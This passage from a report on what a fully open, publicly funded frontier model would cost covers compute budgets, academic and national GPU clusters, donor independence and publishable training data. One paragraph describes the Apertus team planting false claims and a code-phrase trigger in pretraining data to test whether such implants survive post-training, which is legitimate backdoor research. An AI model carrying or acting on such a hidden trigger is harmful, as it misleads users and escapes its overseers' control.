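The Stanford row shows what one university can do with its own cluster. Stanford Marlowe's *First Hero Run Scheduled* (2026) announced the 30-day reservation for a 32-billion-parameter "world model", a different kind of model from a chatbot. Stanford Marlowe's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026) confirms that the team completed the run.

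Only Trinity has a published price, $20 million. Spread over the 33 days, that would be more than $12 per GPU-hour, well above the list price of a B200, so the sum probably covers more than the final run. Marin paid nothing for its compute, which the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation donated. Open Athena doesn't say what the gift was worth, so $13.6 million is only an estimate of what a paying customer might have spent on the same hours.

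List prices are probably too high for a customer who rents thousands of GPUs for months. The draft prices DeepSeek V3.2 at $12 million for 3 million GPU-hours, or $4 an hour. DeepSeek's own cost for the base model was about $6 million, which is roughly $2 an hour if most of those hours went into the base model. The table's totals for large projects are therefore uncertain by a factor of about two. That matters to a university deciding whether it can afford Olmo 3, but a Grok 4-sized run is far beyond a university's budget at either price.

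### What a headline price leaves out

DeepSeek-R1 is the most famous cheap model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek spent roughly $6 million on a base model and then $294,000 teaching it to reason. The "$300,000" in the article's subheading covers only the second stage, which was about 5% of the combined compute cost. Neither figure includes staff or failed experiments. A university that budgeted $300,000 to build its own R1 would run out of money before it finished training the base model.

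A project also pays for GPUs while they aren't training the final model. Dial's schedule set aside about 25 days to get everything working on the new hardware and 15 days as a buffer, on top of 80 days of training. Using 768 GPUs for 120 days comes to 2.2 million GPU-hours, or about $20 million at list price. That is 50% more than the table shows, and it excludes any work done on other machines.

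Experiments can cost more than the final training run. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* estimates that training a notable model between 2022 and 2025 cost around $18 million on average, and that experiments and data generation can double total compute costs. It cites a 2025 Epoch AI analysis titled "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". If that is right, OpenAI spent more than twice the cost of its final runs on compute.

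Marin seems to have managed with much less. Its scaling ladder, a set of four small models used to predict how the large one would behave, took about 1% of the final run's compute, according to 虎嗅网. Marin's two earlier mixture-of-experts models add about another 9%, by Dial's totals. The true overhead is higher because Marin ran many other tests, but the difference from OpenAI is plausible. Dial kept close to designs that had already trained without trouble, and wanted the model to resemble published ones so that the team could reuse earlier findings. Frontier companies have no published design to follow at the scale they are trying to reach. To match them, a public project would also have to pay for exploring new designs.

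Failures add costs that are hard to budget for. In Arcee's early runs, the routing component stopped using some of the experts and the model stopped improving. The team fixed this with a new balancing method and five other changes, but it was short of time and had to introduce all six together, so it presumably couldn't tell which ones were needed.

Reinforcement learning needs compute of its own because the model has to produce the text it learns from, usually over many attempts at each problem. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, for a total of about eight. Generating text also tends to use GPUs less efficiently than pretraining does. R1's 5% is a weak guide to how much compute this stage needs today, because an agent working through a long task on a computer produces far more text per attempt than a model solving a math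 problem.

Post-training is also easy to underfund. Arcee post-trained Trinity for less time than planned because its cluster time was limited. Marin made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and Feuer traces the released one through a lineage of 14. A budget for only those 14 would omit most of the models Marin tried.

Synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written, adds a further cost. More than 8 trillion of Trinity's 17 trillion training tokens were synthetic. The Decoder doesn't give the size of the model that wrote them, but if it had as many active parameters as Trinity itself, the writing alone would have taken

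$$2\times(13\times10^{9})\times(8\times10^{12})\approx2.1\times10^{23}$$

Generating Trinity's synthetic text took compute equal to an estimated 16% of that used for pretraining. A generator with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek V3.2, would have raised the share to 45%. These estimates leave out the compute for reading the original web pages, which the generator rewrote to make most of the synthetic text, so the real share could be about twice as high.

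After training, someone has to run the model for people who want to study it. At the draft's prices, running one full-precision copy of DeepSeek V3.2 continuously on eight B200s costs $74 an hour, or about $650,000 a year. That is much less than training costs, but grants often end when training ends.

### Whether falling costs close the gap

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a university might wait until a frontier-level run becomes affordable. Published estimates of how fast the required compute falls range from about 3 to about 60 times a year, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's estimate, near the bottom, averages many years of progress in predicting text. Estimates near the top track how much compute later models need to match a given capability, starting from the date when a model first reaches it. They include the benefits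 of better post-training and of learning from text that stronger models wrote. They also count later models that match the earlier one on the chosen tests but aren't as good in general. The high estimates are more relevant to a public project that is trying to catch up, but they probably overstate how fast the required compute falls.

Marin's record falls between these extremes. Snowball's pretrained version beat the project's earlier 32-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the FLOPs, according to Feuer, and the two runs were perhaps a year apart. But the older model was easy to beat. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, recalls that the team guessed its training settings and had to change the model repeatedly after training became unstable. Some of the tenfold gain therefore comes from avoiding those mistakes.

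Savings in FLOPs don't translate fully into savings in money either. Hall reports that one of Marin's mixture-of-experts models needed 6.7 times less compute in theory than the project's older dense recipe, but the gain on actual chips was only 3.6 times. GPUs spend more time exchanging data when each token goes to different experts. Dial says the speed his team could get from the hardware influenced the 535B model's architecture more than theoretical efficiency did.

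Hardware is also improving. Nvidia reports that the DeepSeek model runs at 1,648 trillion operations per second on the GB300, up from an earlier 606 trillion on the GB200. Nvidia is comparing its own products, and some of the gain may come from software. Hardwareluxx found that better software alone made training 20 to 85% faster on the same Nvidia hardware in the latest tests from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Public projects get some of these improvements for free. Nvidia added the method behind its 12,288-GPU result to Megatron-LM, the open code on which the Apertus team based its own. The team's design changes also improved efficiency by 30 to 40% in small-scale tests.

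Suppose, then, that the required compute falls by a factor of g each year. The time until a run the size of Marin 535B could match Grok 4, counted from Grok 4's release, is

$$t=\frac{\ln 185}{\ln g}$$

With g at 60, this is 1.3 years, or about October 2026. With g at 3, it is 4.8 years, or spring 2030. Marin's model will be a useful test of these estimates once its builders have post-trained it. If it falls well short of Grok 4, a g of 60 is too optimistic, at least for a public team.

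But this calculation keeps the target still. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute behind frontier models grows four to five times a year. Companies also benefit from efficiency gains, including all those that academics publish. If a company's compute grows by a factor of G each year while a public project's stays the same, and both become more efficient at the rate g, the ratio between them after t years is

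$$\frac{C_{\text{company}}\,G^{t}\,g^{t}}{C_{\text{public}}\,g^{t}}=\frac{C_{\text{company}}}{C_{\text{public}}}\,G^{t}$$

The efficiency gains cancel out, and the gap in compute widens by a factor of G every year.

They do affect how long the public project takes to reach a level that the company has passed. Companies' combined progress is a factor of Gg a year, so a project with a fixed amount of compute falls further behind each year by

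$$\frac{\ln G}{\ln (Gg)}$$

years. If G is 4.5, the delay grows by about seven months a year when g is 3, and by about three months when g is 60. Faster efficiency gains therefore soften the problem without solving it. To keep the delay constant, the project's compute would have to grow as fast as the companies' does. Marin's $13.6 million would become $61 million after one year and $275 million after two, less whatever the project saved through cheaper hardware.

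A public project could do better than this if its efficiency improved faster than the companies' did. It can copy published methods and train on text from stronger models, which is how followers often close a gap. But the companies can read everything Marin publishes without sharing their internal research, so it would be unwise to plan a budget that depends on the public project improving faster.

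### Three budgets

The cost of a comparable model depends on which of the earlier targets a project chooses. The estimates below price the final run at the list prices above, then add the same amount again for experiments, post-training, synthetic data and idle machines. They exclude salaries. Marin's experience suggests that this allowance is generous for a project following the frontier, though OpenAI's suggests that it is too small for one leading it.

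| Target | Final run | Cost of final run | Total compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research threshold | Olmo 3 to Marin 535B | $6 million to $14 million | $12 million to $27 million |
| Delayed parity | Inkling-sized, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | about $61 million | about $120 million |
| Parity | At least Grok 4-sized, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs | $1.2 billion to $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion to $5.5 billion |

The budget for a research threshold can be far smaller if the behavior under study appears in weak models. The Stanford team had earlier reached 45% of the H100's theoretical speed on the same machines. At that rate, its 30 days would provide about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, nearly twice what Snowball's pretraining used. A mixture of experts would run less efficiently, but even at half the speed, a single university cluster could pretrain a model of Snowball's size in about a month, using $0.6 million worth of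 GPU time. The larger budgets are more relevant to a project that studies serious cyberattacks.

For delayed parity, Inkling is a reasonable guide to the size of the run. At its release, it was the strongest American open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index but trailed the best Chinese ones. Its total is approximate because its training data included images, audio and video. The $61 million assumes a public team would work at Marin's speed. At Nvidia's speed on the GB300, the figure would be about $27 million.

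Public funders have paid sums about this large before. In August 2025, Ai2 (2025), the maker of Olmo, announced $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from Nvidia to build fully open models for science. That $152 million would cover the compute for one attempt at delayed parity and leave a little for staff. A lasting program would need a larger sum for each new generation of models or have to accept a growing delay.

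The budget for parity is a minimum, because it only covers matching a model from July 2025. If frontier runs have kept growing at Epoch AI's rate, a run in November 2026 would be six to nine times as large and cost around $9 billion at list price, even on GB300s running at Nvidia's speed. Companies that own their machines pay less, and a public laboratory could probably negotiate a discount. But even at half the price, the run would cost three times the $1.5 billion that US government agencies gave to all academic AI research in 2021.

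## Obtaining the machines

Few academic teams pay cloud list prices. Most use machines that their university or a government has bought, or that a company or donor lends them. These machines cost the team little or nothing, but hundreds of other researchers usually want them too, so a team's share matters more than the total number of GPUs.

### What a typical researcher can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. About 60% were PhD students. For a single project, a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest data-center GPUs, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

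Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. One reported waiting two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits grew much longer around deadlines. For 41%, the cluster could not run one job across several nodes (servers, usually with four or eight GPUs each), so their models had to fit on one server. The sample is small, and the survey was shared through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so it may overrepresent people annoyed about the shortage.

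Khandelwal and colleagues then estimated how long such hardware would take to retrain published models, including several from EleutherAI's Pythia family. They timed a few training steps and scaled the result up to a full run, so actual training would take somewhat longer. The table gives their estimates in days.

| Model | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 3 | 2 | 1 |
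| Pythia, 1 billion | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 170 | 77 | 32 |

These times depend on careful tuning. With default settings, the one-billion-parameter model would need 41 days on four A100s instead of 18. The improvement comes partly from faster code and partly from saving memory, for example by splitting the data structures used in training across GPUs so that each GPU can process more text at once. EleutherAI originally trained the model on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days, compared with 72 for the tuned version.

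A group with an eight-H100 server, which cost about $250,000 at the time, could therefore pretrain a seven-billion-parameter model in about a month. That is enough for controlled experiments, and Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field suffers when academics assume they can't afford to run them. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers credited its strong results to its training objective, and it took about three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective contributed less than they had thought.

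But the same server is far too small to pretrain the models discussed here. It would need 13 months for Marin's Snowball and 24 years for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, even if that model fitted in its memory. These estimates assume the server runs at 45% of its theoretical speed, the share a Stanford team reached on its H100s.

A later study, *Chasing Compute*, reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models) from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing power were more likely to be accepted. The amount of computing power did not correlate with whether the authors worked in academia or industry, probably because companies rarely publish papers about their largest training runs.

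### University and regional clusters

Some universities have bought much larger clusters since ChatGPT appeared. Harvard, Princeton and the University of Texas each acquired hundreds of H100s in 2023 and 2024. The University at Albany paid $16.5 million for a system with 192 Nvidia GPUs, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, SUNY officials celebrate new supercomputer at UAlbany* (2024). That is about $86,000 per GPU, or the price of renting an H100 for a little over two years at $4.50 an hour. A university that keeps its cluster busy for five years should save money, although it also has to pay for electricity and staff.

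However, a cluster that size would take a long time to train a large model. Over five years, 192 GPUs provide 8.4 million GPU-hours, nearly six times what Marin needed to train its 535-billion-parameter model. Marin used 768 GPUs at once and finished in under three months. On Albany's cluster, the same number of GPU-hours would take most of a year, and no one else could use the cluster during that time.

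In Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (October 2025), Russell Wald of Stanford HAI said that even the richest universities typically have only a few hundred advanced GPUs. Several American states are therefore trying to pool resources.

New York's Empire AI is the furthest along. It serves universities including Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state's two public systems. The original 2024 plan, described in EIN Presswire's *Empire AI Consortium to Make NYS a Global Leader in AI*, combined $275 million from the state with more than $125 million from the members and from private partners including the Simons Foundation and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg. The total has since grown to $500 million, according to WXXI News' *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB's North Campus* (2026). Secunda, who chairs Empire AI, told WXXI that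 there is now "less money for academia" and that the state and private donors are trying to make up for it.

Empire AI's first system, Alpha, opened in October 2024 with 24 nodes, each with eight H100s or H200s, according to RPI's *Empire AI*. The second, Beta, cost $40 million and has 288 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, fewer than 40% as many GPUs as Marin used. Beta came fully online in August 2026, and in SUNY's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), the governor's office called it the most powerful academic research computer in the country. Construction of a permanent center began in Buffalo in November 2026, and RPI expects a third system in 2027.

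UBNow (2026) reports that Beta has 11 times Alpha's capacity for AI training. Since Beta has one and a half times as many GPUs, each would have to train about seven times as fast as one of Alpha's. Actual training runs suggest a much smaller gain. The Stanford team got about 445 trillion operations per second from each H100, and Marin got 470 trillion from each GB200, the chip in Beta. The two teams trained different kinds of model, but the 11-fold figure probably compares theoretical maximums.

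More than 120 projects and 320 users share Empire AI, according to Columbia University. Each member institution gets an allocation of "service units" that its researchers can use on different kinds of node. If the projects divided both systems equally, each would have about four GPUs, which is what Khandelwal and colleagues' typical respondent had in 2024. Empire AI's GPUs are better, and some projects will get far more than four, but pooling hasn't removed the shortage.

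Other states are earlier in the process. New Jersey announced a shared supercomputer in October 2026, backed by more than $125 million in public and private money. WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Launches NJ Supercomputer Initiative to Drive Innovation* (2026) reports that the machine should double the combined supercomputing capacity of all the state's research universities, which shows how little they have now. California's CalCompute was still exploring whether to build a public cluster when Marketplace covered it. Researchers at smaller institutions can also use the National Research Platform, which pools GPUs from many campuses and handles much of the system administration, according to NJEdge (2026). It is useful for teaching and small experiments, but GPUs in different cities exchange data too slowly for ordinary large-scale pretraining.

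### National and European machines

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on machines that belong to federal agencies, universities and companies. It began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making it permanent, GovExec (2026) reports. As part of this, NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with its counterpart in Texas. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) says the center will coordinate the owners of the machines, build a single application portal and support users. At $7 million a year, the center will make existing computing easier to get but won't add much more.

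The pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, by the grants company Granted AI, puts the capacity of NAIRR's machines at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, so the figure is only a rough guide. An equal split among 900 teams would give each the theoretical speed of about four H100s, though the teams didn't all need the machines at once.

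If one project could use all of that capacity at a third of its theoretical speed, it could complete a Marin-sized run in 25 days. But the machines are spread across many sites, and no single job could use them together. Many are also poorly suited to training such a model, since most federal supercomputers aren't optimized for the latest AI work, according to Marketplace. NAIRR is better suited to studying existing models. For example, the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models on a university supercomputer in Illinois.

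NSF also supports model building directly, providing $75 million of the $152 million that it and Nvidia awarded to Ai2. That money goes to one team and its partners, so other universities benefit mainly from what Ai2 releases. Hanna Hajishirzi, a University of Washington professor who works with Ai2, told Marketplace that access should extend beyond a few non-profits and universities. She wants new public infrastructure and probably subsidies for commercial providers.

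Europe has larger public machines, and Swiss researchers have already used one to build a language model. Alps, at the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS, has 10,752 GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with a CPU. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model used about 6 million GPU-hours there. At the H100 list price, that would have cost $27 million, but the team received the time as a public research grant. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,400 of the same chips, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. The EU's AI factories, public centers built around supercomputers such as JUPITER, also offer time to start-ups, so academics there compete with companies for it.

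### How long would Alps need?

Training Apertus on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by its builders' estimate, which is slightly more than the simple rule gives. On 4,096 GPUs, each processed 723 tokens per second. The speed per GPU was therefore

$$\frac{6.74\times10^{24}}{15\times10^{12}}\times723\approx3.25\times10^{14}$$

operations per second. If all 10,752 GPUs in Alps worked at that speed, a run of C FLOPs would take

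$$t=\frac{C}{10{,}752\times3.25\times10^{14}}\approx\frac{C}{3.5\times10^{18}}\ \text{seconds}$$

The training time t is about 9 days for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, at a reported total of 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and about 4.5 years for a Grok 4-sized run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

Both figures assume uninterrupted training. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, Apertus should have taken 59 days on 4,096 GPUs, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days realistic with overheads. Allowing for the same overheads raises the estimates for Alps to 14 days and 7 years. The Marin-sized run might take closer to a month, because a mixture of experts runs less efficiently than a dense model like Apertus.

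The table compares Alps with other machines, again assuming that one project uses the whole machine without interruption. The speeds come from Apertus for the European rows, Stanford for the single server, and Marin for Empire AI Beta.

| Machine | GPUs | Marin-sized run | Grok 4-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 8 H100s | 24 years | over 4,000 years |
| Empire AI Beta | 288 GB200s | 7 months | over 100 years |
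| Isambard-AI | about 5,400 GH200s | 18 days | 9 years |
| Alps | 10,752 GH200s | 9 days | 4.5 years |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 GH200s | 4 days | 2 years |

Europe's public machines are clearly big enough for the research threshold, and probably for one attempt at delayed parity. An Inkling-sized run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would take all of Alps 36 days without interruptions. Parity is out of reach even for JUPITER, which would need two years for a run the size of Grok 4's. Grok 4 came out in 2025, and companies would have moved on long before the run finished.

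There is also a limit to how long any training run is worth continuing. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* considers a developer who has a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting earlier gives the run more time, but the developer has to buy older chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate g each year, a run that lasts L years can perform a total amount of computation proportional to

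$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

This is largest when L is 1/g. Epoch AI used a growth rate g of 0.281, which gives an L of about 3.6 years. A team that expected its run to take longer would do better to wait for faster chips. Training methods also improve, so the sensible limit is even shorter. A seven-year run on Alps would therefore be a mistake even if CSCS offered a team the whole machine.

### Why a team gets less than the machine

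CSCS wouldn't offer that, because other scientists need Alps too. Xu and colleagues report that the Apertus team's reservation for version 1.5 grew from about 150 nodes (600 GPUs) to 600 nodes (2,400 GPUs), which it shared with related projects. Midway through the work, another project needed the entire machine for about two weeks, and Apertus could train only on nights and weekends.

The larger model normally trained on 2,048 GPUs. With that many GPUs and the same allowance for overheads, a Marin-sized run would take about 72 days and a Grok 4-sized one about 37 years. This is still generous by academic standards. CSCS allocated 9 million GPU-hours to the whole project, more than four times the 2 million in the logged pretraining runs. The 9 million excludes idle time and the related projects, so most of the difference presumably went to experiments, post-training and evaluation.

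Supercomputing centers also usually limit how long each job can run, so that others get a turn. CSCS extended the limit to 48 hours for the first Apertus model, but a 90-day run would still need at least 45 consecutive jobs. The team had each job queue the next one, and CSCS set aside a group of nodes with spares so that the next job could start quickly. A team without such help might wait days between jobs, as some of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents did.

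Records for version 1.5 show that this stopping and starting slowed training. In its longest stage, the larger model trained for 463 hours in 65 separate stretches, an average of about seven hours each. Over the whole run, its effective speed was about 30% lower than its speed while training smoothly. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to starting jobs, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures.

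Interruptions are likely to be more frequent on chips that a cloud company lends or discounts on condition that it can reclaim them at short notice. If each interruption still wasted about two hours, halving the stretches between interruptions would bring the loss to about 60% of the time. A team can reduce the loss by saving its progress more often and restarting automatically, but this takes engineering work that a team with dedicated machines can mostly avoid.

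Public supercomputers also age while companies replace their machines with newer ones. Nvidia reported a speed per chip for the DeepSeek model on the GB300 that is about five times what Apertus got on Alps, though an independent test would probably find a smaller difference. A supercomputer is normally used for several years, and Khandelwal and colleagues assume five when they compare prices. For most of that time, its users will have older chips than the companies they are trying to keep up with.

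### Gifts and independence

Donated computing can be quicker to get than a share of a public machine, and it has become important to fully open models. Google's TPU Research Cloud lends researchers its AI chips, called TPUs, free of charge. According to Open Athena, Marin trained its earlier dense models through this program. Marin trained Snowball on v4 TPUs, which Google announced in 2021, so old chips can still produce a useful model. For the 535-billion-parameter model, it moved to much newer Nvidia chips donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori.

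Nvidia also promised Ai2 $77 million. Nvidia co-founder Chris Malachowsky and his wife Melody gave $75 million to New Jersey's supercomputer, about 60% of the announced total. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in NAIRR.

Critics worry that researchers who depend on such gifts will be less willing to report bad news about the industry. Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI, told Marketplace that AI companies may avoid publishing findings that expose them to regulation or liability, as tobacco companies did with lung cancer. She strongly favors research done without money or help from powerful technology companies. But even EleutherAI relies on grants and donated cloud services.

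Marin's backers haven't answered this objection directly. When they announced the Huang Foundation's gift, Huang said it would let researchers everywhere help shape the next generation of AI, and David Siegel, the founder and chairman of Open Athena, emphasized that Marin makes every code pipeline, experiment and training log public. That openness offers some protection. Marin also published a prediction of its model's test score before training finished, so a donor would find it hard to have an embarrassing result quietly changed.

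Openness helps less when a gift discourages research. A team that needs another gift for its next model may avoid a topic that would annoy the donor, and that decision won't appear in the training logs. Donated chips also influence what kind of model the public gets. Marin's designers chose an architecture partly for its speed on that hardware.

Some donors have a more serious conflict than others. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who trains large models, so it has little reason to protect any one company's safety claims, but more reason to dislike research that supports limits on large training runs. An AI company that lends computing power to a team testing that company's models has a much more direct conflict. In both cases, it would help to know whether the donor can end the gift early or see results before publication, which Open Athena did not specify in its announcement.

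Apertus had the most independent arrangement of these projects, because a public center owned the machines and granted the time on them. The center's supercomputer, Alps, also runs on Nvidia chips, but Switzerland bought them and doesn't need Nvidia's goodwill to keep using them. That independence seems worth some delay for a model meant mainly to check companies' safety claims, but for most other research, refusing donated chips would mostly mean training smaller models.

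## Assembling training data that can be published

A team can't release a fully open model if it trained the model on text it isn't allowed to share. It can still publish everything about its model if it only borrows the chips. The blog post *Public Intelligence* calls data "the actual hard part" of building a public model.

Reviewers need the training data to answer questions they can't settle by testing the model, such as whether it saw a test's questions during training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues searched the post-training data for Apertus and found hundreds of test problems translated into other languages. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues inspected a sample of the 9,114 suspicious examples in one multilingual dataset and estimated that 71% were real test questions in translation. Both teams removed what they found.

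Published training data also helps researchers study where a model's behavior comes from. The Apertus team planted false claims about Pokémon in the pretraining data, with 50 documents for each claim, along with a code phrase meant to make the model reply in German. The team wanted to know whether what the model learned from these additions would survive post-training. Other researchers can study this too, because they know exactly what the training data contains.

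A company that keeps its training data secret has more freedom in choosing it. The company can pay a publisher for text under a contract that forbids sharing the text, and people whose work it uses without asking may never find out. An open project publishes its data, so anyone can search it for their own work and complain.

Hall (2026) writes in *There is no posttraining data commons* that open models still get most of their pretraining data from public sources, while the large companies seem to have moved on to their own web crawlers. The largest of these public sources is Common Crawl, which has archived web pages since 2007 and now holds about 10 petabytes.

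### How Apertus chose its data

Apertus is a good test of how far a public project can go, because its builders set unusually strict rules and measured some of the drawbacks. They used only sources that anyone can download, and published the code that rebuilds the training data from them. The team also used this code to regenerate part of the data for version 1.5 after an automatic cleanup on the Alps supercomputer deleted it.

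The next rule concerned the consent of website owners, who can tell crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. Most dataset builders either ignore that file or follow only the version in place on the day of the crawl, so a newspaper's 2019 articles may still be used to train a new model even if it blocked AI crawlers in 2024. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text. If a site blocked any of a dozen or so AI crawlers, they removed its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This reduced one English collection from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens and the main multilingual one from 47 to 45 trillion.

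Most of these objections seem to have been aimed at companies, but Apertus removed the text anyway. Sites that blocked OpenAI's crawler account for 82% of the removed English documents, while sites that blocked the non-profit Ai2's crawler account for 6%. Sites that blocked Common Crawl account for 64%, and if those blocks stay in place, future public archives will also lack their new pages.

Following the rule is still not the same as having permission. The team kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file was unavailable and didn't check domains outside the top million in each group. A site-level rule also doesn't cover copies, such as an article that someone reposted on another site.

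In Version 1.5, how much data is kept depends heavily on the default for sites with no recorded preference. For one collection of images and text, removing only the sites known to object would discard about 2% of the images. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files the team had on record would discard about 96%, because the team had no such record for the sites behind most of the images. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call their data "permissive content", which is generous, since for most web pages it means only that the team found no objection.

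To protect personal information, the team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. It identified them by their format, which doesn't catch names or home addresses. It skipped this step for code and math data because the method produced too many false positives there. It also removed the 5% of documents rated most toxic in each of nine languages.

The license rules applied mainly to code and post-training data. The team accepted post-training examples only if their license allowed redistribution and commercial use. It also rejected "share-alike" licenses, which require anything derived from the material to carry the same license. That excluded Stack Exchange, a large archive of questions and answers. The team was less strict about pretraining data, which included Wikipedia even though it also has a share-alike license.

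The team trained the larger Apertus model in five stages on the text that remained. The table shows how much text the team had prepared for each stage, calculated from its list of datasets. The totals for the second and third stages count some pages twice because the English collections overlap.

| Stage | Position in training (trillions of tokens) | Prepared text (trillions of tokens) | Main content |
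|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5 | 8.6 | Educational English pages, pages in other languages, code, some math |
| 2 | 5 to 9 | 9.1 | More strictly selected English pages |
| 3 | 9 to 12 | 9.3 | More math |
| 4 | 12 to 13.5 | 2.9 | The best-rated web pages |
| 5 | 13.5 to 15 | 3.0 | Wikipedia, translations, more openly licensed code, practice tasks |

Apertus had enough text at every stage, even after the removals. But good text is much scarcer than text in general, and the last two stages had only about 3 trillion tokens available. A public run as large as the one behind the open-weight model Inkling, which used 45 trillion tokens, would have to repeat its best text many times or include lower-quality text.

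### Making the model forget exact wording

A model that sees a passage often enough may store it almost word for word, which creates copyright and privacy problems. Apertus's builders tried to prevent this with a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training target:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{T}G_i\,\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The loss on the left is the error that training tries to reduce, and T is the number of tokens in the passage. G_i is 1 if token i counts toward the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. About one token in 50 is excluded, or 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion. The model still reads these tokens but is never trained to predict them. To reproduce a 500-token passage from memory, it would have to guess about ten of them, and a wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original.

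The gaps must fall in the same places each time the passage appears in training, or the model would eventually learn every token. The training program therefore chooses the gaps with a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before each position.

To test the method, the team added passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, to the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the trained model the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. They used Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original reappears in the right order, where 1 is a perfect copy. The larger model scored about 0.18 both on passages it had seen 128 times and on passages it had never seen. Unseen passages score above zero because any two texts share some common words.

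But 22 of the 10,672 passages scored 0.7 or higher. All came from much-copied works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appear elsewhere in the web data with different line breaks. Line breaks affect which tokens the method hides, so a token hidden in one copy can be visible in another. The method therefore gives the least protection to widely copied texts, which presumably include popular works still under copyright.

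Goldfish loss seems to reduce a model's capability very little. In trials with models of up to 8 billion parameters, those trained with it scored about as well on standard tests as those trained without it.

### What the rules cost in capability

Respecting opt-outs also appears to have little effect on performance so far. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), a study from EPFL, found that respecting robots.txt did not significantly reduce models' general ability. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more sensitive to missing text. The study also found losses in specialized fields such as biomedicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best material. The missing text might therefore affect a project on biological risks sooner than one building a general chatbot.

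A stricter approach is to use only text that is out of copyright or that its owner has openly licensed. EleutherAI and its partners collected eight terabytes of such text in the Common Pile, released in June 2025. They used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They reported that these models were competitive with models of the same size from Meta's first two generations of Llama, which were trained with similar amounts of compute. This result doesn't show that openly licensed text alone could support a model near the frontier, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and the larger run used less than a seventh of the tokens that Apertus did.

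Following license rules hurt the model more visibly in post-training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained the smaller Apertus model on Tulu 3, a public collection of example conversations, with and without the examples that broke their license rules. The 13 scores in their table average 46.6% with those examples and 43.5% without them. They report that the average fell by 5.8%, from 0.443 to 0.417, but those two numbers match the results of a single test of social bias.

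The whole drop comes from two scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test. The other eleven scores average 45.5% without the rules and 45.6% with them. One MMLU score fell from 53.8% to 39.1%, and the other, which uses stricter grading, fell from 51.3% to 25.3%. The widening gap between the two suggests the model often failed to give its answer in the expected form. If so, new examples could probably recover part of the loss.

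Together, these results suggest that the data rules explain little of the gap between Apertus and the best open-weight models. The results are weaker evidence about a much larger model, or about a future in which many more sites opt out.

### Why post-training data are scarcer

Pretraining could draw on the trillions of words people had already put online for other reasons. Reinforcement learning requires tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly, and Hall argues that no comparable public stock of them exists.

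Each task has four parts. A task to fix a software bug includes a copy of the program from before the fix, a request such as the bug report, tools such as a command line, and a grader that checks whether the model succeeded. The grader can run the program's own tests.

Software is the easiest field for this because programmers keep old versions and write tests, and a computer can return to the same starting point after every attempt. Even so, most of the raw material is unusable. SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding tasks, began with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 Python projects. Only 11,407 of them had been accepted, came with a linked bug report and changed a test, and only 2,294 of those became tasks that ran properly.

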